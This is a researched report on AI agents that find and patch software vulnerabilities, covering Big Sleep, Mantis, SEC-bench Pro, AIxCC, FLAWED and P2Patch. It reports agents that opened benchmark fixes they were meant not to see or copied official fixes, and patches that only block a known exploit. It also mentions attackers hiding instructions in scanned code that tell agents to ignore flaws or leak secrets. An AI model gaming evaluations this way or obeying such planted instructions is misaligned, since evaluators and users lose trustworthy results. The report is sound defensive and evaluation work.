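Harnesses can catch some of these errors if they also check results. A sorting function, for example, should return the same list however the input was shuffled. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* describes a system that adds such checks to existing harnesses. In this 2026 study, three hours of fuzzing on ten projects produced crashes in two projects with the original harnesses and in all ten with the extended ones. Some of the new crashes may be false alarms, since a model can get the expected relationship wrong.

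Some code is reachable only after a long sequence of correct steps, or with input that random changes are very unlikely to produce. A fuzzer without example inputs, for instance, will hardly ever assemble a valid PNG image. The examples that FuzzAgent collected raised its branch coverage by 20%, and Sheng and colleagues found five more bugs by adding generated examples to 14 harnesses that had found nothing.

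Code that a fuzzer has reached can still contain flaws. The password program runs its `strcpy` line on every input, so a coverage report would mark the line as tested even if the fuzzer had tried only a three-letter password, which causes no overflow. Google's generated target for the cJSON library found such a flaw, a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written target. The same lines can behave differently with other settings or data, so new targets may be worth writing even for well-covered code.

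AI agents that read code can find some flaws that fuzzers miss, and fuzzers can find some that the agents miss. Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite that the company's researchers could not find again by fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Big Sleep with a specialized fuzzer on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In experiments with flaws reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%, so many flaws would still be found by only one method.

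### A test file as the product

Writing a fuzz target comes close to the bounded service that Drexler described. The system receives source code and returns a file of test code, which never becomes part of the software that users install. A bad target wastes computing time and perhaps a maintainer's time, but it cannot add a flaw to the library. Once the file exists, ordinary software can run it for years without a model, whereas Kilian and Ingram point out that continuous scanning with the most capable models is too expensive for most projects.

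The agents need permission to compile and run code, and FuzzAgent's agents also search the web for build instructions. OSS-Fuzz-Gen runs each agent in its own container, which limits the damage from mistakes.

Anyone can confirm a crash by rerunning the saved input, but that doesn't show whether the bug is in the library or the harness. The faulty libaom harness, for example, would crash every time its image format and memory didn't match. FuzzingBrain therefore also reproduces each crash through the library's public functions before reporting it. Seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom meet a stricter standard because a crafted file or command can trigger them in the library's own tools, without a harness.

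## AI agents that read code to find vulnerabilities

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if one of its inputs happens to trigger it. An AI agent can first look for suspicious source code and then write an input to test it. In the eight-byte password program, for example, an agent would notice the call to `strcpy`, trace the input back to the keyboard, and find no check on its length. It would hypothesize that a long password overflows the buffer, then test this by running the program with a sanitizer and entering twenty letters. If the sanitizer stopped the program, the agent could report the flaw with the input that triggers it. Otherwise, it would go back to the code and try another hypothesis.

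Following the data is much harder in a large program. An agent that sees only the function that misuses an input may report a flaw that an earlier check already prevents. AVDH, a system from Google's security company Mandiant, therefore collects the surrounding code before it assesses possible flaws. According to SecurityBrief US, AI agents first draft a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the software, and a person has to approve it. Other agents then list every place where outside data, such as web requests, enters the program. They also gather the functions that clean the data and the checks on users' permissions.

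### Naptime's four tools

Google's Project Zero team began working on such an agent in mid-2023. The team called it Naptime, joking that researchers could nap while it did their jobs. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe the four tools it gives a language model:

- The code browser displays the source of any function or variable and finds every place that refers to it.
- A Python interpreter lets the model do exact calculations and generate complicated inputs.
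- The debugger runs the program with a sanitizer and can pause it at a chosen line to inspect its data.
- The reporter ends the attempt. The model either gives up or submits an input, and conventional software then checks that the input really crashes the program.

Because of that last check, a convincing but wrong explanation does not count as a finding.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of small generated programs with deliberate flaws. Meta had originally shown the model a program and asked for a single string that would exploit it, with no room for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows in that test. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. On harder memory errors, it scored 0.76 in twenty attempts, but only 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy way to crash some of the programs.

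Naptime starts afresh for each attempt because separate attempts worked better than one long one. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses in a single run, but this proved very inefficient.

They did not think these scores meant that the tool was ready for daily use. Each test program was short and certain to contain a flaw, whereas much of a security researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

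### A SQLite flaw that fuzzing missed

One way to choose where to look is variant analysis, which starts from a recently fixed bug and searches for similar ones. After one bug is found, "there is probably another similar one somewhere" (Google Project Zero, 2024), because programmers often repeat a mistake and a fix may correct it in one place but not another. Project Zero had repeatedly seen attackers exploit variants of old flaws. A known bug also gives a language model a much more definite task than a request to find anything wrong with a program.

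By then Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. For its first large trial on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. They removed trivial changes by hand, gave the agent the remaining changes with the developers' descriptions of them, and asked it to find related problems in the current code.

One of the changes concerned queries on virtual tables, which compute their contents instead of storing them. Big Sleep, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged a possible error in how SQLite handled some of the conditions in such queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but its copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed. So it searched the source for a built-in virtual table and chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. While experimenting with this table, it crashed SQLite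 in a function only loosely connected to the change it had started from.

The function subtracted 1 from each column number to get a position in a seven-entry array. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 but uses −1 for the row ID, so a condition on the row ID gave position −2, before the start of the array. Big Sleep had a debug build, in which a built-in check stopped the program at this point. Release builds leave out such checks, so the function would have overwritten part of a memory address that it was about to use, and an attacker could probably have exploited that.

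Big Sleep's hypothesis was vague during the search, but the agent accurately explained the cause after the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day it was reported, in early October 2024, before it reached an official release.

SQLite was one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, so Project Zero investigated why fuzzing had not found the flaw. OSS-Fuzz's harness did not include `generate_series`, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the flaw. The team then fuzzed the same program Big Sleep had tested, using example inputs that contained the necessary keywords, but the fuzzer did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Code coverage gave the fuzzer little guidance, and it did well only if it started from an input very close to one that triggered the flaw.

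The Big Sleep team used the fuzzer AFL, which is poorly suited to database queries because most random changes to a query make it invalid. They thought a fuzzer designed for the target would find at least as many vulnerabilities as their agent. By 2026 that was no longer clear, since Big Sleep did somewhat better than the specialized fuzzer in Groß's comparison on V8.

### CVE-2025-6965

On July 15, 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

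Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw, a spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). The group passed its few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to look for the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests the search was much like variant analysis, but started from the attackers' traces instead of a bug that had already been fixed.

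*SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025) reproduces Google's technical description. When a query computes totals or averages, SQLite numbers the columns involved. It stored these numbers in a 16-bit field, which holds values up to 32,767. If a query had one column too many, the number wrapped around to a negative value and SQLite read and wrote outside an array, as it had in the 2024 case. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to generate a valid query with that many columns by chance, but an agent reading the code can notice the size of the field and work out what to try.

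Google reported the flaw on June 28 and lists it as fixed on June 30. SQLite dates the corrected release to June 28.

Assessments of the danger differ. Google called the flaw critical in its announcements but rated it high severity in its technical advisory, where it warned that an attacker might be able to run code. SQLite's developers say that someone who can already insert any database command could use the flaw to read past the end of an array. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it important rather than critical because it is hard to trigger. An attacker would usually need to exploit another weakness first to insert such a command.

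The flaw and its fix are public, but Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the clues, so outsiders cannot confirm that the attackers knew of this particular flaw or had a working exploit. It is also unclear how much of the search was done by people.

In its announcements that July, Google said Big Sleep had found "multiple" real vulnerabilities. The announcements refer readers to a public list but don't give a total or the share that maintainers have fixed. Groß's count is more recent but covers only V8.

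### Mantis and the problem of false reports

Betz and Shah (2026) write in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google built Mantis, a system for scanning whole code repositories, because crude AI scanning is wrong so often. They put the share of correct reports at under 7%, which means more than 13 false reports for each real flaw. They do not describe the code or models behind this figure, so it is better read as a warning about careless scanning than as an error rate for AI in general.

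Google runs a full version of Mantis internally and has released the core as open source. The guide to the public version, Google's *Mantis Skills*, divides the work into many small stages. The main ones up to the confirmation of a flaw are:

1. An agent searches the repository's history for past vulnerabilities, which may have variants.
2. Agents summarize each file, then each folder, then the whole repository. Later agents use these summaries to decide which files to open, which reduces the text they have to process by over 85%.
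3. An agent writes a threat model based on the program's structure and history.
4. A strategist agent turns the threat model into a prioritized list of investigations.
5. Research agents carry out the investigations, following data through the source files.
6. One agent merges duplicate findings. A reviewer then removes likely false positives according to set rules, and a critic removes findings that would not matter in real use.
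7. An agent writes code to trigger each remaining flaw and runs it in a sandbox with no network connection.

According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google recommends small, fast models for the stages that sort and merge findings, and more powerful ones for the stages that reproduce flaws and write patches.

Stricter filtering with broad rules can discard real flaws along with false ones. Google warns users not to treat a finding as false just because the risk seems low. Sandbox tests can also mislead. An agent may fail to reproduce a real flaw because it cannot set up the right conditions, or it may succeed only under conditions that no attacker could create, as when a faulty harness crashes a library that has no flaw. Google therefore wants a security expert to verify every finding before anyone sends it to a maintainer.

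Betz and Shah give no accuracy figure for Mantis itself, so their account does not show how far it improves on 7%. Such omissions are common, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises the same objection to the showcased discoveries of Anthropic's Mythos model. Readers cannot tell whether those examples are representative without the false alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

Published totals are also inconclusive. AVDH has produced tens of thousands of findings, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. They have led to 12 CVE numbers, with another dozen flaws in disclosure. Some findings may concern private software, where flaws do not normally get a CVE number, so the low CVE count may understate the yield.

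Scanning also carries risks for whoever runs it. Mantis executes code that a model has just written, and Google tells users to keep it away from production systems and sensitive data. Google Cloud also warns that comments or third-party components in the scanned code can contain hidden instructions from attackers, telling an agent to ignore vulnerabilities or leak secrets.

### What SEC-bench Pro asks

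Benchmarks avoid some of these uncertainties by testing agents on known vulnerabilities. *SEC-bench Pro*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), contains 344 real vulnerabilities: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and 137 in the Linux kernel. All three programs have millions of lines of code and regularly handle untrusted input.

For each vulnerability, the agent receives the old, flawed version of the program. The instructions list the source files to examine, the type of flaw and the kind of error it should cause, but not the flaw's exact location or cause. The agent has 90 minutes to write a JavaScript or C program that triggers the flaw, and it may not use a fuzzer.

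Grading is harder than checking for a crash, because the agent may have triggered something other than the intended flaw. Lee and colleagues run each submission on the flawed version, the fixed version, and the latest version. A language model then compares the results with the description of the intended flaw. In GPT-5.5's runs on V8, 58 attempts caused a crash, but only 49 triggered the intended flaw.

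Scores have risen quickly. In an earlier benchmark, *SEC-bench* (2025), the best agents triggered at most 18% of the flaws, even though they were given the sanitizer's error messages as a hint. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the harder SEC-bench Pro. Google DeepMind lists much higher scores for newer models.

| Model | SEC-bench Pro score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.4% |
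| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 88.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 90.5% |

Google initially limited Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders, as Kovacs reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (2026).

Differences in test conditions could explain part of the rise. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel tasks with internet access and more lenient grading, and some of its logs show it opening the fix that the benchmark was supposed to withhold. It solved 106 offline under stricter rules. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the fixes, since every flaw in the collection is public.

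Every SEC-bench Pro task contains a flaw and gives the agent the flaw's type and the files to read, so a score of 90% does not mean that a model would find 90% of the unknown flaws in a program. The score also does not penalize false reports, because a task counts as solved if any one submission works. Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 927 programs for V8 and solved 23 tasks.

Other benchmarks give agents more help. Lee and colleagues criticize CyberGym, a popular collection of flaws from OSS-Fuzz, because its descriptions can name the faulty function. SC Media reports that Google's specialized model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym.

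While attempting the evaluation's set tasks, agents also triggered two V8 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, which is the best evidence that these skills carry over to unknown flaws. One vulnerability let an attacker escape the sandbox that V8 uses to contain memory errors, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for it.

### What agents and fuzzers each miss

Agents have an advantage when a flaw depends on an unusual but logical condition, such as a row ID treated as a column or a column count too large for its field. They can also examine code that no harness calls and look for errors that never cause a crash, such as a missing permission check. To confirm such an error, the agent has to demonstrate the harm without a crash, for example by logging in as an ordinary user and opening an administrator's file.

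Fuzzers do better than code-reading agents when a flaw arises from a long chain of events that is hard to foresee from the source. Betz and Shah say that code scanning provides breadth, while fuzzing uncovers deep flaws in running programs. SEC-bench Pro offers some indirect support, since GPT-5.5 solved 77% of the kernel tasks but only 48% of those in the JavaScript engine V8 and 44% in another, SpiderMonkey. A program can call the kernel's functions directly, so the agent mostly has to work out which calls to make and in what order. A JavaScript engine repeatedly recompiles and rearranges the code it runs, so the agent has to steer it indirectly into a particular internal state. A fuzzer works without a theory of how that happens and can keep testing inputs for months at little cost.

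AI models also miss flaws that other models find. In SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29, with only 20 in common. In Google's own tests on V8, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. The other models missed ten of the 55, according to ThaiCERT (2026). A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, so defenders have good reason to repeat it with another model.

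The flaws that AI finds are often serious. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) cites research by Google that found half of them can let an attacker run code remotely. This may be partly because researchers tend to use the tools on exposed and widely used software first.

Models may be much weaker on software unlike anything in their training data. The Big Sleep team noticed that their agent already seemed to know more about SQLite than they did, and it used that knowledge to take shortcuts. According to Schneier on Security, results will probably be poorest on industrial control systems, medical device firmware, custom financial software and older embedded systems.

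## AI-written patches and how they are checked

Once an agent or a fuzzer has confirmed a flaw, someone has to change the code so that the flaw is gone and everything else still works. AI systems can now write such patches for a few dollars each. A thorough system takes six steps:

1. It runs the exploit, or the input that causes the crash, to reproduce the flaw.
2. It traces the flaw to its root cause, which may be far from where the program crashes.
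3. It edits the code.
4. It reruns the exploit on the patched program.
5. It runs the project's tests to find out whether the patch has broken anything.
6. It looks for other routes to the same flaw.

Many systems skip the search for other routes, and some skip the tests as well.

### Stopping the exploit without fixing the flaw

Suppose an agent has to repair the eight-byte password program. The reported exploit is the nine-letter wrong password that overwrites the `success` flag. The agent adds a line that sets `success` back to zero right after `strcpy` copies the input. The exploit now fails, and the correct password still works. But `strcpy` still writes past the end of the buffer, and a longer input can overwrite whatever comes after the flag.

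Another agent might reject any input longer than eight letters. That is better, but whenever the owner logs in, the zero byte that ends the correct eight-letter password is still written just past the end of the buffer. Rejecting input longer than seven letters would stop the overflow but also lock out the owner. A complete fix enlarges the buffer to nine bytes and rejects input longer than eight letters. If the program also had a password-changing function that copied text in the same way, it would need the same fix.

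All three bad patches would pass a check that reruns the nine-letter exploit and watches for the welcome message. A test that logs in with the correct password would catch the lockout. With a sanitizer on, running the exploit would reveal the flaw in the first patch, and entering the correct password would reveal the flaw in the second.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it stops the known exploit, and correct if it removes the flaw without damaging anything else. Published success rates often count all plausible patches, which makes them much higher than they would be if they counted only correct ones.

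### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

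The final had 48 scored tasks, drawn from 24 open-source projects in C and Java. Systems had to search a whole project in 16 tasks and only a recent change to a project in the other 32. The organizers planted 63 flaws. They modeled most of these on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand so that a language model could not reproduce a fix from its training data.

A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw earned up to two, because a patch saves a developer more work. Late answers earned as little as half the points. The organizers tested each patch against the inputs that all seven teams had found, which made it harder to win points by blocking a single exploit. However, a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points on a task, even though a maintainer would have had to read all the bad submissions.

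The teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA reports these results as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 77% and 61% because it counts 70 planted flaws instead of 63. The extra seven were probably in five projects that the organizers excluded from scoring.

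The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six of them in C. They wrote patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java projects.

Patching took an average of 45 minutes. The competition's best-known figure, $152, is the average cost of a successful task of any kind, including tasks as small as judging whether an alert was true. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That total also covered finding the flaws and work duplicated across teams, so the cost of a patch alone must have been much lower.

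*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the system's eight patching agents, each using a different strategy, together produced plausible patches for 42 flaws, while the best single agent produced them for 29. The organizers accepted 31, so about a quarter of the patches that had passed the team's own tests were not good enough. The organizers did not disclose which ones they rejected.

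DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

### An agent for OSS-Fuzz bugs

The competition's planted flaws may differ from natural ones, so a study of real bugs from OSS-Fuzz offers a useful comparison. In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* (ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference), Yuntong Zhang, Wang and colleagues adapted a general repair agent into one for security work, CodeRover-S.

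Fuzzers give an agent little information about a bug. A sanitizer's report lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, but the mistake may be in one that had already finished. In Kamailio, a server for internet calls, the developers fixed a crash by changing the function `skip_name`, which was not on the sanitizer's list. CodeRover-S therefore reruns the exploit, records every function the program calls, and adds those names to the report. It also gives the model the types of the available variables, since models otherwise tend to invent some and produce code that does not compile.

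CodeRover-S, using OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote plausible patches for 61% of 588 randomly chosen flaws. Switching to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share from 62% to 72% on a smaller sample. The recorded function calls contributed less than two percentage points of that 72%.

The researchers then examined 88 of the plausible patches by hand and judged 40 to be correct. Some of the others handled only the case in the exploit and missed similar ones, such as text consisting entirely of spaces. Others made changes unrelated to the flaw. If the 88 are typical, Gemini correctly fixed about a third of the flaws rather than 72%.

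The results were similar for 45 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. CodeRover-S produced plausible patches for 33, and the researchers judged 12 of those patches correct. They submitted nine, since other people had already fixed the remaining three flaws. Maintainers merged five. Two of the rest went to inactive projects, and human-written fixes arrived before the other two.

Yuntong Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace their own inspection. Claude Sonnet 4 approved all 12 correct patches but also nine of the 21 incorrect ones. GPT-5, on its highest setting, approved eight correct patches and eight incorrect ones. A project that relied on either model alone to approve patches would have merged almost as many incorrect patches as correct ones, though newer models may judge better.

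### CodeMender

Google DeepMind introduced its patching agent, CodeMender, as a research project in October 2025. It combines Gemini models with tools that analyze code with and without running it. These tools help it find the root cause of a flaw and check that a patch fixes the flaw without breaking the program. CodeMender can also rewrite old code to remove an entire class of flaws. By the time of the announcement, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes, all under human supervision (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*).

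CodeMender's patches passed 72 sets of reviews, which is good evidence that it can write useful patches. But its success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many other patches people discarded.

In July 2026 Google released CodeMender to business customers as a managed service in public preview. The new version builds an exploit and runs it in the customer's sandbox to confirm that the flaw is real. It then delivers a tested fix as a list of changed lines for developers to review. A second language model checks whether the change follows the customer's rules and leaves the program's main functions intact. Given how Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 performed as judges, this check is better treated as an extra filter than as a guarantee.

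The service fits Drexler's idea of a bounded task fairly well, because the customer supplies the code and the sandbox and receives a proposed change. Google offers only governments and trusted partners a more capable version, which uses a model trained for security.

### The FLAWED study

The most pessimistic results come from 1Password, which makes a password manager. In August 2026 its new research team published FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a study of AI-written patches for difficult flaws.

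*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the special access their makers grant to security researchers, on six severe flaws. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message system ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each official fix required substantial changes in several files, functions or code paths. All six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that studies of older flaws can give an artificially high success rate because the models may have seen the fixes.

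The models worked in three ways: they wrote a patch in a single attempt, could run a validator and try again, or explored the project freely. The researchers combined each of these with nine prompts, some of which contained incomplete or false information about the flaw. With 20 attempts at each combination, the models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

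A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror* report the results for the remaining 6,080 patches.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
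| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | about 49% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%, but it was only 31% even with vetted, correct guidance, and it fell to 15% with false information about the cause or the remedy. The first version of the paper apparently reported a much higher rate with correct guidance, since flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the study, quotes 65%.

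More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI passed users' text to a component that could execute it as code. The models often patched this by disabling certain characters in the text first, which stops the known attack but may not stop one written differently. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

Generating and automatically validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude. At a 26% success rate, each good patch would cost about $10, and someone would still have to work out which of about four patches was good.

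### What is wrong with FLAWED

Language models also graded the patches. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, which worked without its earlier notes, and one from the other model. According to flyingpenguin, which quotes later pages of the paper, the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

Some of these errors made the models look better than they were. The Linux developers' first fix for Copy Fail, the kernel flaw, contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change. The same error appeared in 248 of the models' 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. Counting the others would raise the share of patches that added a fault from 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome flaw, a use-after-free, the graders approved many patches that only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

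Other choices made the models look worse. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The review found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. It also found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied, though Trail of Bits warned that this measure of success is too generous.

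Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a program to repair open-source software. In its first week the program produced 64 proposed code changes in 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits is therefore not a neutral party on FLAWED, which criticizes two of the program's patches. But Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, found further problems in FLAWED, including arithmetic errors and a claim that there was very little earlier research, when there was a good deal. FLAWED also describes a reading by three colleagues in the industry as peer review.

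These faults make the 26% unreliable as a precise figure, but they do not account for the kinds of failure, which anyone can examine because 1Password published all the patches.

### Why success rates range from 26% to 90%

Three more studies from autumn 2026 provide context for FLAWED. In the first, Northwestern University researchers asked AI agents to fix 112 real bugs from 84 projects. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the official fix in only 61%. For one PHP bug, a patch could stop the crash by returning an error for any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept. PHP's older tests did not detect this.

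*PatchBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. It moves flaws to new places and alters the surrounding code so that remembering an old fix does not help. It checks patches with both crashing inputs and harmless ones. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent tested.

*CWE-bench* (2026) gives the most favorable results under a demanding standard. It covers 185 types of weakness, and agents have to find the flaw as well as repair it. The leading agents solved 79% of the tasks within four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved the most tasks on the first attempt, cost $1.85 per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 58% on the first attempt and cost four cents per attempt.

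| Study | Flaws | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | 63 planted | Blocks all teams' exploits, keeps the program working | 68%, all teams combined |
| Yuntong Zhang and colleagues | Sample of OSS-Fuzz bugs | Blocks the known exploit | 72% |
| Yuntong Zhang and colleagues | Same sample | Correct on human inspection | about 33% |
| Northwestern | 112 real bugs | Stops the crash | about 90% |
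| Northwestern | Same bugs | Passes the maintainers' tests | about 61% |
| *PatchBench* | 213, altered | Blocks crashing inputs, handles harmless ones | 59% |
| *CWE-bench* | 185 types of weakness | Passes checks of behavior | 79% in four attempts |
| FLAWED | 6 hard ones | Closes all known routes, changes nothing else | 26% |

The studies' results differ much less when judged by the same standard. If a patch only has to stop the known exploit, FLAWED's 86% is close to Northwestern's 90%. Under stricter standards, every study gives a much lower figure. FLAWED's is the lowest, partly because the flaws it tested were the hardest and some of its prompts were misleading.

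Another limitation of FLAWED is that its 6,080 patches cover only six flaws. The success rate varied considerably between them, so a different choice of flaws could have changed the average a great deal. The study is informative about severe flaws that need changes in several places, but Northwestern and PatchBench are better guides to the many flaws that need a new one-line check.

Better models also account for some of the difference. Google's first system for patching fuzzer crashes had a 15% success rate, according to Meta (2025). CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that FLAWED left out the strongest models of the time, such as Anthropic's Mythos. But the 79% result on CWE-bench allows four attempts, and a developer fixing a new flaw has no known answer to check which attempt succeeded.

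Agents' measured success also depends on test conditions. In the Northwestern study, telling agents how to build and test the project raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. Some agents also found the official fix online or in the project's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes agents that searched for a bug's number and copied the fix word for word.

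People make the same kinds of mistakes, but FLAWED does not measure how often. The kernel developers' off-by-one error is one example. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes another, in which a Linux patch for CVE-2018-7191 added a check on device names that introduced a new vulnerability. A later patch fixed it.

### Attacking the patched program

One human mistake of this kind lasted more than nine years. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. An attacker could name a file `../escape.txt`, and the library would follow the two dots and write it outside the folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check blocks `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but allows `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. The 2025 fix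 added a slash to the end of the folder's path before the comparison.

Rerunning the original exploit could not have exposed this gap. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a system should attack each patch it writes. In P2Patch, one agent writes an exploit and another writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then attacks the patched program by another route. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block the new exploit as well as the original. After the last round, ordinary software replays all the exploits and runs the regression checks, so neither agent judges its own work.

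In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the final patches on exploits the agents had never seen, to measure how complete the patches were. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7% of the exploits that the official fix also blocks, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code working in a single pass. They also blocked 62.5% of the exploits that still worked after the official fix, compared with 42.1% for Claude Code.

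This is a clear improvement, and in some respects P2Patch did better than the human developers. But about 15% of the attacks that an official fix would have stopped still succeeded. The attacking agent may also find nothing more only because it has run out of ideas or time.

### What it would take to merge a patch without close review

An automatic check has to run the exploit on both versions of the code and confirm that it works on the old one and fails on the new one. A failed build or a timeout must count as no result, because the exploit also fails when the program never starts. Language models can help rank patches, but their judging results in the ICSE study and in FLAWED are too poor for them to make the final decision.

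The check must also include attacks that the patch's author has not seen. A separate agent can look for these attacks, as in P2Patch, and a fuzzer can run on the patched code for a few hours. Keeping some exploits out of the repair process makes the test fairer, for the same reason that translators need held-out inputs.

Testing whether a patch preserves ordinary use is harder. Northwestern's best test was the one maintainers had written for the official fix, but a newly found flaw has no official fix, so no such test exists. Someone has to write one, ideally before seeing the patch. Comparing the old and new versions on many legitimate inputs would also help, because a security patch should rarely change how the program handles them.

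Before relying on its check of AI-written patches, a project should measure how many bad ones get through. It could test the check on the 6,480 patches from FLAWED and on incomplete human fixes like the one in plexus-utils. If the check rejected nearly all of them, the project could reasonably merge small patches to well-tested code after little more than a glance at the results. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode expects a similar arrangement, in which people mostly confirm that an automatic cross-check went well, but he told CyberScoop that it is too early to let agents merge code freely.

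Patches that change several parts of a program still need an expert to read them. Anthropic advised 1Password to have such patches read by an expert, and the P2Patch researchers reviewed their patches by hand after the automatic checks. AI may save little work on complex patches because, as Mierczuk and colleagues argue, judging one with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one.

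## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

A correct patch doesn't protect a machine's owner until someone merges, releases and installs it, and a different person usually does each step. One example is Dnsmasq, the network program in many home routers, where Anthropic's models found an overflow now listed as CVE-2026-4892. A device can trigger the overflow by sending an overlong identifier when it asks for a network address.

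A security expert first triages a flaw like this, confirming that it is real and new and judging how serious it is. After receiving a private report, the program's maintainer patches the flaw and releases a new version. Linux distributions then copy the fix into the older versions they still support, a process called backporting. Router makers build the fix into their own software, and the router's owner has to install the update.

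### Project Glasswing

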